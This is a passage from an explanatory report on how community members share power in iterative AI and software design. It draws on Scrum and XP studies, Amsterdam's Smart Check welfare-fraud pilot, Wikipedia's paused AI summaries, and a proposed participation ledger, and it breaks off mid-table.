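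Fischer also argues that today's language models are much better at solving a given problem than at questioning it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, everyone framed the problem as keeping intruders out, and regulators required cockpit doors that nobody could force open from outside. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one of these doors to lock out the captain and crash the plane, killing 150 people. Fischer suggests that a language model might have helped the designers think of other dangers, but concedes that this is easy to say in hindsight. Fischer also cites Shin and colleagues (2025), who found that experienced designers got new ways of framing a problem from such models while inexperienced ones did not. A community group might therefore get a polished fraud-detection tool in an afternoon, but no help in asking whether the city should rewrite its confusing form instead.

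Evaluating a change to the benefit model would take longer than coding it. Claimants could have a new screen by the evening, and the developers could retrain the model overnight. But the city would still need to find out which applicants were eligible, wait for flagged people to receive their money, and collect 1,360 cases.

Faster building can make evaluation harder. A team that releases a new model every two weeks gets only 100 eligible cases for each version, too few to learn much about any of them. If it tests each of 13 fortnightly versions against the previous one at 5% significance, it has about an even chance of at least one false positive in six months, even if nothing has changed. It would do better to keep the model fixed for those six months and let claimants revise the letters and the assistant's prompt every fortnight. The claimants would still need the power to stop the model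 at once if a single case showed a serious problem.

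## Who decides what changes in the next cycle

Suppose a claimant asks the imaginary city to stop treating irregular income as a sign of fraud. Someone has to write the request down, decide whether it goes ahead of forty others, and judge whether the new version does what the claimant wanted. Someone also pays the team, and someone can end the project. Different people may hold these powers, so claimants could have one without the rest.

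### What Scrum's rules settle

In Scrum, the product owner is accountable for writing and ordering the items in the backlog. Schwaber and Sutherland allow the product owner to delegate this work, so claimants could write their own items or even propose an order, but the product owner still makes the final decision. Developers have a less obvious power, because they estimate how much work each item needs. If they estimate three months for a change to the model and two days for a clearer letter, most product owners will probably choose the letter.

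Once work meets the "Definition of Done", a written standard of quality, the team may release it before the sprint review and without approval from anyone outside the team. Schwaber and Sutherland warn against treating the review as a gate that work must pass. Claimants could therefore arrive at a review to discuss a model that started scoring applications the week before.

The Definition of Done does give claimants a way to influence what gets released. An organisation can set one for all its teams, and a team can't release work that doesn't meet it. The city could use this to require that a claimants' panel approve each new model before it scores a real application. This would be an unusual use of the rule, but it would let the panel block a model, which reviews alone don't allow.

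The rules don't cover who pays the team or who appoints the product owner. Cancelling a sprint ends at most a month's work, but whoever controls the budget can end the project. Some product owners have little authority and mostly turn a manager's orders into backlog items. A claimant who persuades such a product owner still has to persuade the manager.

Hundt and colleagues' committee fits awkwardly into this scheme because it sets the project's direction alongside a product owner. Schwaber and Sutherland write that a team using only parts of the framework isn't doing Scrum. Whatever the method is called, claimants need a written explanation of what happens when the committee votes for a change and the product owner leaves it at the bottom of the backlog.

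### Suggesting, choosing and building

*Design decisions and the sharing of power in PD* (Bratteteig and Wagner, 2014) divides design into four activities: creating choices, selecting among them, making the selected ones concrete and evaluating the result. At the clinic, patients might suggest evening appointments, a free bus or better reminders. The product owner picks the reminders, the developers build them, and the patients try them at the review. The patients have then helped to create the choices and evaluate the result, but the product owner has made the selection.

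The two researchers draw on projects they worked on. In the 1980s Florence project, hospital nurses and designers each ranked what they wanted to build and then met to negotiate. The nurses' first priority was support for the meeting where one shift reports to the next. It did not look technically challenging, but by then the designers understood enough about nursing to accept the nurses' argument for it. The nurses also sketched the screen they wanted, and the designers used the sketch as the specification, although the screen turned out to be hard to program.

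Children had much less control over Sisom, a tool that seriously ill children use to report their symptoms before seeing a doctor. Healthy schoolchildren stood in for the patients and contributed drawings, stories and their own words for symptoms. The designers then watched recordings of the workshops and chose among the ideas without the children. A graphic designer polished the chosen ideas before the children saw them again, and Bratteteig and Wagner write that this "seduced" the children into confirming them. Children with cancer evaluated the tool only when it was almost finished.

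The third project, IPCity, built a tool for picturing changes to an urban site. Professional planners wanted every object at exactly the right scale. Most of the ordinary citizens who tried the prototype didn't think such precision was necessary so early, which reinforced the designers' earlier decision not to prioritize it. The citizens got what they wanted, but the designers already agreed with them, so the case provides little evidence of what would have happened if they had disagreed.

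Bratteteig and Wagner conclude that users have the best chance to participate in creating choices and evaluating results, and that the selection among those choices shows how seriously designers take users. An agile review mostly lets users suggest and evaluate.

The researchers don't think users must share in all four activities. Although adults picked Sisom's features, sick children still gained a way to describe their symptoms in their own language, and the hospital recorded what they said. But those adults were trying to help the children, and a fraud department has a different relationship with claimants.

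Their most practical suggestion is that projects state which options they chose, which they rejected and why. A city could keep refused requests in the backlog with a reason beside each. After six months, claimants might find that the team had accepted eleven of their twelve requests about letters and none of the five about the model. They would be unlikely to notice this pattern from one review to the next.

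### A waterworks where managers were the customer

The German waterworks that Kautz studied had tried several times to build an operations system on a standard business package. It then hired a small firm that used XP, and about 12 developers moved into one of its buildings. The 12 interviews took place over three days and covered nearly a third of the development team and some of the future users.

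The system's four subprojects covered work from customer management to sewer maintenance. Each subproject had a manager or team leader from the waterworks as its on-site customer, and these four would also use the finished system. Iterations lasted three to six weeks, with a demonstration of working software every week. Some customers came almost daily to watch the developers work, which the developers sometimes found disturbing.

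| Power | Scrum's rules | The waterworks project |
|---|---|---|
| Write the requests | The product owner, or a delegate | The developers, from lists the firm drew up with the on-site customers |
| Set their order | The product owner | The developers and the on-site customers together |
| Accept the result | The team, using the Definition of Done | The on-site customer in charge, after a test with staff |
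| Pay for the work | Not specified | The waterworks |
| Stop the project | Not specified | Presumably the management of the waterworks |

Kautz explains that the developers, instead of the customers, wrote the user stories because the waterworks' people were mostly operational staff with less practice in writing and abstract description. This reduced the on-site customers' influence less than one might expect. One of them said that nearly every story still needed a conversation, often at the end of an iteration, when people saw the software and realised that the developers had misunderstood them. The firm made no design decision without the on-site customers' agreement.

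Other employees had a smaller role, commenting at presentations in their departments. One of the firm's managers spent two weeks at the station that organised duct cleaning to see whether the software suited the work. One user, however, became a full member of the development team. After each iteration, four to six people, including future users, spent a day testing the new functions. The waterworks manager in charge then approved the version, approved it with conditions or rejected it.

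One of these managers told the company's leadership that the team built only what employees wanted. Kautz thinks this overstates it, since most employees supplied information and comments while the on-site customers made the decisions. The on-site customers also wanted more testing. "The tests were good, but there were too few," one said.

Kautz therefore found almost no democratic empowerment, except that managers had authority over their own and their staff's workplaces and the staff council, which represents employees, had a peripheral role. But Kautz later credited the same project with democratic empowerment too. The difference between the two judgments matters mainly if a team leader's authority over a department counts as workplace democracy, which the early union researchers would hardly have accepted.

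In the duct department, better planning made the staff reductions possible. The short cycles gave duct cleaners several chances to say whether the software suited their work, but Kautz does not report any occasion when they could decide how the savings were used.

Most of the evidence that employees were content comes from their managers. The researchers also visited only four months into the main phase, ten months before the project finished on time and within budget, so their interviews don't cover how employees felt about the finished system. The longest interruption had come earlier, after a year of prototypes, when internal politics at the waterworks halted the project for more than a year. The people at the planning games had no obvious way to prevent it.

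### What AI projects let people decide

The waterworks system wasn't AI, and its on-site customers had unusually strong rights. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Yang and colleagues looked for similar rights in AI projects by examining 80 research papers and interviewing 12 people who had written some of them.

They compared the projects on four questions: why the project needs participation, what is open to discussion, who takes part, and what form participation takes. For each question, a project can consult people, include them, collaborate with them or let them own the process. At the clinic, patients might comment on a screen (consult), discuss options the clinic has prepared (include), draw up options themselves (collaborate), or decide how the whole project runs and its outcome (own). With this scheme, unlike Arnstein's ladder, a researcher can record that a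 project gave people real control over one thing and none over another.

Most projects only consulted people:

| What happened | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| People helped to shape the interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| Researchers met the same people more than once | 18 |
| People had input into the model, such as its features or decision threshold | 8 |
| People helped to set the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
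| Community members took part throughout | 3 |
| People could rule out AI | 0 |

(Gautam's figure of ten projects for scope and purpose is probably a slip for 10%.)

The zero is less damning than it looks because Delgado and colleagues searched for papers about designing AI systems, and a project whose participants rejected AI in the first week would probably never have produced one. The other figures are harder to discount. In particular, 62 of the 80 projects did not report meeting any participant more than once, so most participants could not have checked whether the next version reflected what they had asked for.

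The interviews suggest that many researchers wanted to share more power than they had. One industry researcher described targets that "come from the top of the organization, and then trickle down", and said they had to fight management on participants' behalf. Another said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree that something is always better than nothing, because a token exercise can crowd out a more serious one. Their interviewees' position is still understandable, since a researcher who runs the workshops may have no more control over the budget than the people who attend.

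Many projects also let someone else speak for the people affected. Teachers played the part of children, actors played patients, and one company asked employees from similar backgrounds. The public involvement officer who acted as product owner for the dementia app was also a proxy, but did meet the participants.

A few teams used a model as the proxy. They asked people to choose between pairs of cases, trained a model on the answers and let it vote on their behalf. In one project that allocated resources, people at first favoured their own neighbourhoods but came to care more about poverty as they worked through the comparisons. The researcher compared modelling their values to "trying to hit a moving target". A city could retrain such a model every month, but somebody would still have to decide when the claimants' old answers were too out of date to use.

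These figures cover research published up to 2023, mostly at computing conferences. They largely leave out companies that revise their products with users but don't publish papers about it, so they are weak evidence about commercial practice, either in that period or now.

### What stopped Smart Check

Amsterdam's participation council could advise the city about Smart Check but not vote on it. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later obtained several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants. Their investigation, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), explains how the council lost the argument and why the system ended anyway.

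The council included benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff first presented the plan for Smart Check to it in autumn 2021, and the council still opposed the plan after two more meetings. "Everyone was against it," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. People remembered a separate, recent scandal in which a childcare benefits algorithm used by the Dutch tax authorities had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents. The national government had resigned over it in 2021. Paul de Koning, who managed the Smart Check pilot, doubts that the council would ever have approved the system.

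The council stopped engaging with the project after six months. By then it had changed some of the model's variables but not the city's plan to use the model.

Two months after the council's formal objection, the developers tested their first model and found that it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. They changed how much weight each group's past cases carried in training, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants closed. In the live pilot of nearly 1,600 applications, bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It also flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed a closer look.

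On openresearch.amsterdam, the city describes the model's performance much more favorably than the journalists do. The journalists' account seems more reliable, since they had the data and no project to defend.

De Koning and others wanted about another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the pilot instead. He later said that an algorithm with enormous bias would have been very difficult to justify and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The Pulitzer Center article contains no evidence that the participation council's advice, by then 20 months old, was decisive. The participation council's members had predicted the problem, but the alderman acted when he had seen a bad result and had to answer to the city council.

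That elected council didn't learn of the project until March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Its members might have forced a decision in 2022 if they had known about it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

### What stopped Wikipedia's AI summaries

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, dropped its plans for a trial much faster. It wanted to put short, simple AI-written summaries at the top of articles and developed the idea in small steps. According to the Foundation's MediaWiki project page, *Simple Article Summaries*, staff discussed such ideas with editors at a conference in August 2024 and tested a prototype with eight people that October. In December they added summaries to a browser extension for two weeks. Readers opened a summary on about 8% of the page views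 that offered one, and 75% of the 101 people who answered a question about the summary found it useful.

Each test led to a larger one, and the next was to be a two-week trial on Wikipedia's mobile site in June 2025. This was careful, iterative design by most standards. The Foundation listed editors' interest among the things it wanted to learn, but its planned survey offered them options for adding, removing and checking summaries. Editors who didn't want the summaries could still answer every question about who should check them.

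On 2 June the team announced the trial on *Village pump (technical)*, a public Wikipedia discussion page. One editor checked the sample summary, about dopamine, and concluded that the article supported only one of the summary's five sentences. Others complained that volunteers were already spending hours removing AI-written text. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* quotes another editor, who predicted "immediate and irreversible harm to our readers and to our reputation".

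The feature's product manager paused the launch on 4 June, though many editors asked for it to be cancelled. Soni, Robertsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Happy 7 millionth!*, an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, that the decision took 11 days, but the product manager's message has the earlier date of 4 June.

The editors had no formal veto over the trial either. On the technical village pump, they considered an open letter, a formal poll, a strike and leaving Wikipedia. Some volunteers can edit the site's shared display code and might have used that access to hide the summaries, but the Foundation could have overridden them because it controls the underlying software. When German Wikipedia's volunteers tried to disable an image viewer this way in 2014, the Foundation introduced a new form of page protection to stop them.

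The editors' ability to withdraw their labour was probably the stronger threat. Volunteers write and maintain Wikipedia, and the product manager said that any summary feature would need editors to moderate it. The Foundation could have launched the trial against their wishes, but it could hardly have run the feature for long without them.

Readers had far less influence over the decision. One editor pointed out that many of them might be happy with the summaries, and that only about one in 500 registered editors ever posts on the village pumps. A small and unusually active group had therefore halted a feature intended for everyone else. In the editors' defence, readers who like a summary may not know that it is wrong. The eight people in the usability test had high trust in the machine-generated text, while editors who checked summaries from the December experiment found promotional wording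 and factual errors, as Soni and colleagues report.

### What people can withhold

Wikipedia's editors are more like the workers in the union projects than like benefit claimants, because they do the work and can stop doing it. The four managers at the waterworks could reject a version their company was paying for. Even the Florence nurses had some leverage of this kind, since Bratteteig and Wagner count refusing to use a system as intended among the ways users can offset the designers' power to build it.

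Amsterdam's benefit applicants had no comparable leverage. They couldn't stop applying without losing money they needed, and the city had already trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. When the participation council withdrew, the developers no longer heard from some of their critics, but they still had everything they needed to continue.

When people have nothing to withhold, they need a rule that gives them leverage. Hundt and colleagues' committee is an ambitious version of such a rule. A more modest one would send any formal objection from a body like the participation council to the elected city council, which would have to vote before the city tried the system on real people. In Amsterdam, this could have led IJmker and her colleagues to debate Smart Check in spring 2022. They might have approved it anyway, but residents could at least have held them responsible for that decision.

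A city could also release each three-month budget only after a claimants' panel has accepted the previous three months' work. This would give the panel the power to stop the project. It would also tempt the city to choose an agreeable panel, which is one reason to let claimants' organisations pick its members.

If the council had been able to stop Smart Check in March 2022, Amsterdam would have saved part of what it spent on the project, which the city estimates at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. But the city might never have examined its caseworkers' decisions. It did so while developing the model and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

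When the pilot ended, Amsterdam went back to those caseworkers. Van der Vliet was not surprised that the caseworkers were biased too, and said the council had always thought so. According to the Pulitzer Center article, she and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, the duty to document every change in a person's circumstances, and officials' distrust of people on benefits. A veto over Smart Check would have spared applicants the pilot but given the council no power over these problems.

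## Whether community members can keep taking part

A claimants' panel can block a harmful model only if its members keep coming to meetings, and every extra cycle adds another meeting. Suppose the imaginary city's panel reviews new versions in two-hour sessions. A member would spend 52 hours a year in reviews if the sessions were every two weeks, compared with 8 hours if they were quarterly.

Travel and preparation add to both figures, and they depend more on the number of meetings than on their length. The table includes an hour of travel and an hour of preparation per meeting. It also assumes that a member has a 90% chance of being free for any given meeting.

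| | Every two weeks | Every quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings a year | 26 | 4 |
| Hours in meetings | 52 | 8 |
| Hours including travel and preparation | 104 | 16 |
| Chance of making every meeting | 6% | 66% |

The fortnightly panel takes 13 eight-hour days a year, and almost everyone will miss at least one session. The committee that Hundt and colleagues propose might meet once in each two-to-four-week cycle. At two hours a meeting, that is 26 to 52 hours a year, not counting travel and preparation.

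Developers attend sessions on paid time, but a cleaner whose hours change every week may have to turn down a shift to attend, and a parent may have to find childcare. Fast cycles could gradually leave the panel to people with free evenings, even if nobody intends it.

### Customers with too much to do

The best evidence on workload comes from research on the customer role in Extreme Programming (XP). *XP Customer Practices* (Martin, Biddle and Noble, 2009) drew on interviews with 66 people across eleven XP projects. In her doctoral thesis from the same research, *The Role of Customers in Extreme Programming Projects*, Martin found that teams greatly preferred having a customer on site to working from documents, but the customers were constantly under pressure and worked long hours. Martin thought the approach achieved excellent results but appeared unsustainable.

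Everyone on these projects could name one person, or sometimes a pair, as "the customer". *The XP Customer Team* (2009), by the same three researchers, reports that a larger group was always behind that person, including testers, people who smoothed over office politics and representatives of different departments. When somebody was missing from the group, the customer did the extra work. "We probably needed about three of me," said one customer, who spent about half the time on problems connecting the software to other systems.

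These customers did the work as part of their jobs, as the managers at the German waterworks did. A community that makes more of the decisions has to find more time for this work. Claimants who only attended reviews would have much less to do, but a claimant who took over the customer's powers would also take over the customer's work, such as answering developers' questions between meetings and settling disagreements among other claimants.

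Some teams found ways to make the customer role less demanding. At one company, two end users shared the role and worked together almost all the time. One of them thought it would have been too hard to be the only business person among 10 or 15 technical people. At another company, a programmer who found the customer's user stories too sparse helped write them, and came to better appreciate how many people the customer had to track down. The researchers also describe a "programmer holiday" on a project of their own, in which the programmers spent one iteration on technical repairs. This gave the customers time to work out what the next release needed.

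Meeting less often saves members time only if the meetings stay short. A software company in the study consulted its wider client base through an advisory group that met about once a quarter. Two meetings a year typically lasted several days, and the other two were two-hour webinars. If each long meeting took two seven-hour days, members spent 32 hours a year in meetings, four times the quarterly figure in the table.

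Martin, Biddle and Noble collected people's accounts, not timesheets, so their research can't show how many hours each practice saved.

### Four hundred representatives in Norway

Representatives can also lose touch with the people they represent, even when an employer pays for their time. This happened on a project to give Central Norway, a region of 720,000 people, a single electronic health record system that would serve 40,000 health workers. More than 400 of the region's health professionals helped design it, on contracts ranging from one day a week to full time. They worked in groups, typically on weekly tasks from the American vendor, and decided how to configure each part of the system.

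The regional health authority set up 12 "consensus groups" in spring 2019 to connect these professionals with their colleagues. Each had 16 to 25 members, most of whom did not work on the project. The professionals who led the design groups also led the consensus groups, and one of them held meetings two or three times every six months. Early in the development phase, the leaders asked to make the meetings optional, and the coordinators above them agreed. The consensus groups then lost their potential influence over the project's decisions.

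Researchers later interviewed 14 of the professionals and their colleagues. One leader had to make decisions immediately and couldn't wait two months for the next meeting. The same leader saw no point in a technician sitting through items unrelated to his job. The professionals had also picked up the vendor's vocabulary, which one compared to a "tribal language", while their colleagues still pictured the old system. One professional was reluctant to demonstrate unfinished work because it might put colleagues off, although a demonstration would have helped them understand it.

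Leaders began to contact individual colleagues when they needed a particular fact or wanted to talk over a decision with someone they trusted. One trusted colleague, who had known the leader for almost 20 years, felt that she contributed little new and mainly confirmed conclusions the leader had already reached.

The interviewees mostly worked on one part of the system, and the project had never promised workplace democracy. Its documents sometimes called the professionals representatives and sometimes subject experts. The same thing could still easily happen on an AI project. A claimant who has spent a year discussing labels and thresholds will find it quicker to ask the data scientist a question than to call a meeting of other claimants.

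### People who can't keep to a software team's pace

Some people find frequent changes difficult, even if they take little time. *Agile Development for Vulnerable Populations* (Baez and Casati, 2018) describes building three tools for nursing-home residents, their families and staff, including one that used memories to encourage conversation. Few institutions were willing to join, the staff were often under stress, and some people who began enthusiastically became less cooperative or less available. Even a hint that the system might not suit someone could damage trust, and later reassurance did not always restore it.

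Ethics approval slowed the work further. The team needed it from both the university and the nursing homes, and each request typically took one to three months, long enough for a software team to finish two to six two-week sprints. Baez and Casati recommend seeking approval for a plan that already covers the likely changes, so that later versions need only minor amendments. They also recommend much longer sprints with vulnerable people and short ones with everyone else. A city that revises its own letters may find ethics approval less of an obstacle because it isn't doing research.

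Hundt and colleagues cite Baez and Casati for the finding that rapid interface changes can disrupt vulnerable users. The evidence is thinner than the citation suggests, because Baez and Casati take the point from another project, which built an anxiety-management tool with autistic adults. Researchers on that project had noticed that participants reacted poorly to changes and that participation fluctuated. The finding is still plausible for benefits claimants, since someone who fills in a form twice a year could find a different one each time.

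The autism project used a method called Speedplay, which starts slowly and speeds up once people know each other. In *Speedplay, Managing the Other Edge of Innovation*, Ferrario, Simm and Whittle (2013) also used it with homeless people, on an eight-month project that produced an electronic appointment reminder. The team ran twelve workshops on subjects from microbes to home electronics, so that people could build trust by making things together. Ferrario and colleagues warn that working fast with a vulnerable group from the start, without knowing how its members get on, "can be disastrous". They found it hard to keep either group engaged but don't report how many people stayed to the end.

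Distance sometimes rules out constant contact between community members and developers. Dearden, Rizvi and Gupta (2010), in *Roles and responsibilities in agile ICT for development*, combined XP with participatory design at a farmers' co-operative of about 500 members in central India. Customers and developers are supposed to share a workplace in XP, but the farmers could not leave their fields for weeks at a time, and the developers could not work in villages with unreliable electricity. The two groups therefore met at the start of each iteration to sketch screens on paper, and a project co-ordinator helped them communicate. Dearden and colleagues consider the co-ordinator's role critical. The arrangement suited the farmers' working lives but made the project depend heavily on one person.

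### AI projects after the researchers leave

In AI projects, the researchers may be the ones who stop taking part. For *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) interviewed five AI researchers and examined how 37 AI projects recruited participants. Three of the researchers said the tools they had made for nonprofit partners were no longer deployed after handover. In some cases, the project had ended and the researchers had moved to other universities. In others, the nonprofit had changed how it collected data, which made the algorithm obsolete. One interviewee said there was little funding for maintaining systems.

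Kim and colleagues approached researchers they already knew of, so three out of five is not a reliable failure rate. A project can also help people who don't use its algorithm. One nonprofit decided not to use a researcher's algorithm in its daily work, but the research still helped with important administrative tasks.

Having too few meetings can drive a partner away, just as having too many can. Another collaboration broke down just before the nonprofit was due to start using the algorithm, although its chief executive had been very enthusiastic at first. The researcher thought the nonprofit's staff should have attended far more meetings, including technical ones, so that they felt part of the project.

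For *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people from nonprofits, government bodies and international organisations about 14 AI projects. Only two of the projects had reached real-world use, although some were still in progress. They found the organisations through public websites and reports, which probably favoured projects with more money and better results, so less visible projects may have done worse.

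Short grants explain some of these failures. One organisation sent several ideas to a technology company that was offering a grant. The company chose an idea other than the one the organisation cared about most and provided a student team for three months. The project produced a publication about the team's model, but the organisation never got to use the model.

The organisations also did a lot of work that tends to go unnoticed. One collected about a thousand grass measurements to train a model that estimated grassland quality. Another had to win the trust of mothers who, after earlier scams, were wary of giving their phone numbers to a health service.

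The two successes were a chatbot that answered farmers' questions and a tool that detected misinformation during elections. Both organisations had started their projects to meet their own needs. The one with the chatbot also insisted on staff training, and could keep the chatbot running after its university partner left. Lin and colleagues recommend that organisations co-lead projects from the start and that technology teams train the organisations' staff. Two successes are too few to show what caused them, but training has a clear benefit because it leaves the organisation with someone who knows how to run the system.

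Lin and colleagues interviewed staff at organisations, while Kim and colleagues interviewed researchers. Their work therefore shows more about whether organisations keep taking part than about whether farmers or mothers do.

### Different people at each workshop

A project can also replace its participants on purpose. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops on AI agents, held in 2024 and 2025 with 8, 6 and 43 people. Members of the public, including students, priests and retirees, came to the first two. They used Lego, modelling clay and scrap paper to build 14 imaginary agents and told stories about how these might affect their communities. At the third workshop, officials, AI experts and people from industry and charities judged whether such agents would work and estimated when they could exist.

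Recruiting new people for each workshop brought in a wider range of voices. But the people who had built the agents were not there to explain them to the experts, or to hear why an agent might fail. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that these participants might have benefited from that discussion, and would prefer future participants to stay for the whole process. This is their own reflection as organisers, and they did not compare their workshops with a series that kept the same people.

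The two public workshops also began with an introduction to AI, and the organisers worried that their choice of examples would steer people. If a city invited new claimants to every review, its staff would have to introduce AI each time and would have a lot of influence over what the claimants thought they could ask for.

Keeping the same people involved for years also causes problems if they can't see what happened to their suggestions. Residents of Godsheide, a Belgian village, had been taking part in local planning for ten years when one of them complained of being heard but not included in decisions. Huybrechts, Martens and Devisch explain in *I do not want to be heard* (2015) that residents no longer knew who had acted on their contributions or how. But they hadn't given up, and their citizens' group asked the researchers for help.

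Godsheide's residents worked with officials and property developers to write and distribute an imaginary newspaper dated 2024 that set out their proposals for the village. Huybrechts and colleagues report that this made it easier to find the residents behind a proposal and involve them in the next steps. The residents were planning streets and public spaces, not AI, but claimants could use a similar public record, which would help anyone who had missed a few meetings catch up.

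### What each remedy would keep going

Suppose a claimant persuades the city to stop treating a recent change of address as suspicious. If she returns six months later, she can judge whether the new version does what she meant. If another member of her claimants' organisation comes instead, the organisation can pass on what she asked for. If the city invites ten people who have never met her, the procedure continues, but only the city remembers what it promised.

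Paying participants is probably the most direct way to keep the same people involved, because it can replace the wages they lose by missing a shift. It is also cheap compared with the software. Paying ten claimants €20 an hour for 104 hours each on the panel would cost €20,800 a year, while Amsterdam puts the total cost of Smart Check at about €500,000. The city would have to make sure the pay did not reduce anyone's benefits. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that partner organisations also need money for staff and the extra coordination.

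Pay does not necessarily keep the community involved, though. The Norwegian project paid its representatives, but they still drifted away from their colleagues. Panel members who rely on the fee may also hesitate to vote to stop the project that pays it.

Rotating seats spreads the work among more people. Newcomers may also notice problems that regular members no longer see, as new users of the Australian web portal did. Rotation keeps the community on the panel, but if terms are too short, individual members will leave before they learn whether their changes worked. By the earlier estimate, the city needs about 27 weeks to find out whether wrongful flags have fallen from 10% to 7%. If terms last six months, a claimant who gets the system changed on the first day will leave about a week before the result.

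Short terms also mean more training. A panel of ten with six-month terms would need to train 20 newcomers a year. With two-year terms and five seats changing each year, it would train five, and at least half the members would always have a year's experience.

A community organisation can outlast the panel's members and the researchers. Kim and colleagues' interviewees favoured long partnerships, in which a senior researcher maintains the relationship and one project leads to another. Such a partnership keeps the community involved only if the organisation listens to its members. Its staff have their own priorities, and a director who attends for three years could lose touch as the Norwegian professionals did.

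The XP teams partly addressed this through customer-team members who represented their own part of an organisation, whom Martin, Biddle and Noble call "diplomats". Diplomats had to keep their colleagues informed about compromises and win their support as an agreement took shape. A claimants' organisation could make this a formal duty by requiring delegates to consult members before any vote on the model, and by letting members replace their delegates. But consulting members properly will often take longer than a two-week cycle allows.

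Slower cycles leave time for that and make it easier for the same people to stay, but each meeting then has more to cover. Suppose the developers finish eight pieces of work every two weeks. A two-hour fortnightly review allows 15 minutes for each, while a quarterly review of the same length would have to cover 52, at just over two minutes each. People also don't always come back when meetings are less frequent. The dementia app's two workshops were seven months apart, and only three people attended both. If most participants change between meetings and no organisation connects them, a slow schedule keeps the review procedure going but doesn't keep the same community members involved.

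The claimants don't have to meet as often as the developers. The city could pay a worker at the claimants' organisation to attend the developers' meetings every fortnight, deal with small changes and refer anything that affects the model's data, labels or threshold to a panel that meets quarterly. Panel members would then give about 16 hours a year and the worker 104. The worker would also need the power to delay a release until the panel had met, or the developers could change the model six times between panel meetings.

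This combination seems better than any of the remedies alone, but none of these projects tested it. After a year of fortnightly meetings, the worker may also find it easier to settle a question with the product owner than to take it to the panel, a risk familiar from Norway. The city and the claimants' organisation could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance on a written list of changes that only the panel can approve.

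## Whether a community's decisions survive later versions

Keeping people involved doesn't by itself keep their decisions in force. The same ten claimants could sit on the panel for years while the changes they won in the first month disappear from later versions. A check they wrote could also go on protecting applicants after the panel dissolves.

Suppose claimants have persuaded the imaginary city to stop treating irregular income as a sign of fraud. The developers remove the variable, and the model stops flagging the cleaner whose hours change every week. A year later, they retrain it on newer files that also list each applicant's employers. People with several employers often have irregular incomes, so the model starts flagging cleaners again, although nobody decided to reverse the change. Similarly, a new bias appeared in Amsterdam's Smart Check during its live pilot.

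A supplier can undo a community's decision without knowing about it. If the claimants rewrote the assistant's prompt so that it stopped guessing about deadlines, the supplier's next model might follow that prompt less strictly. A new contract can do more damage. If the panel's right to approve each model is written only into the first supplier's contract, the panel loses that right when the city buys another supplier's tool.

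Other decisions never take effect because the product owner keeps moving them down the backlog. A request can still be on the list after eight months of more urgent work, even though nobody has refused it. When an organisation abandons a tool after handover, all the decisions people made about it also stop having any effect.

### One complaint, from workshop to payment

After fixing a fault, programmers typically store a test that would have caught it and run that test on every later version in case the fault returns. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes doing the same for what communities ask for. Its Participation Ledger is a log, in a format that software can check, that links each contribution to the change it led to and each change to a test that the team repeats at every release. Mushkani was also first author of the five-phase lifecycle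 in which citizens could only recommend suspending a system, and the ledger is a more detailed attempt to give such requests effect.

Mushkani explains the design with a hypothetical complaint from a workshop like those of WeDesign+, a platform where people describe a public space and an AI model draws it. The participants ask for a waterfront promenade and notice that the pictures leave out a continuous path for wheelchairs.

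A facilitator first records the complaint. The facilitator acts as a community steward, with authority to manage consent and act for the participants. The entry contains the prompt, a short reason taken from the workshop notes, and the terms on which others may use them. An evidence standard requires every entry to include the contributor's role, their consent, how long the organisation may keep the material and what it paid. In a sample entry, a resident identified only as P12 receives 50 Canadian dollars and agrees to three years' use for research and design. Contributors can also let the team use their material to test a system but not to train one.

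The developers then change a shared prompt template and add a filter that requires visible ramps and unbroken paths. They record this as a change and must cite the complaint that motivated it. The entries form a graph, so an auditor can start from any contribution and follow the links to the versions it affected. The links record only what the developers say they did in response, so they don't prove that the complaint was the real reason.

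The next step is the test of change, which needs an input, a description of the behaviour people want, and a way to measure that behaviour. Here the input is a fixed set of prompts, and people score the resulting pictures using a guide the participants wrote. Version one passes, and the organisation switches on image generation.

Version two fails the same test. The steward now issues a Capability Voucher, a formal instruction about what the system may do. The voucher pauses image generation until the developers fix the fault and the system passes the test again. Vouchers can also set milder conditions, such as requiring a person to check certain outputs.

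After the repair, the people who contributed the test receive a Participation Credit for catching the fault. A credit records that someone's work was useful again, and each organisation decides its monetary value. Credits can go to a pseudonym or to a whole group, so nobody has to reveal their name to be paid.

Each entry includes a hash, a short code computed from the entry's contents, to make tampering visible. Entries can also contain the previous entry's hash. If someone altered an old complaint, its hash would change and no longer match the copy in the next entry.

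### Four projects with incomplete records

To find out what such a ledger would need, Mushkani reviewed the public documents of WeDesign+ and three other urban AI projects. In one, which produced the Mid-Space and LIVS datasets, people in Montreal wrote prompts and rated AI-generated pictures of public spaces. Another, EVADIA+, turns the results of public consultations into indicators and recommendations for planners. In the third, AI-EDI-Space and Street Review, people rated photographs of streets and squares to train models that score such places.

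Mushkani marked an item "reported" if the documents gave enough detail to fill in a ledger entry, and "partial" if they only mentioned it.

| Project | How it recruited people | Who played which role | Consent and privacy | Pay | Links from contributions to changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIAI, Mid-Space and LIVS | Reported | Partial | Partial | Not specified | Partial |
| EVADIA+ | Partial | Partial | Partial | Not specified | Not specified |
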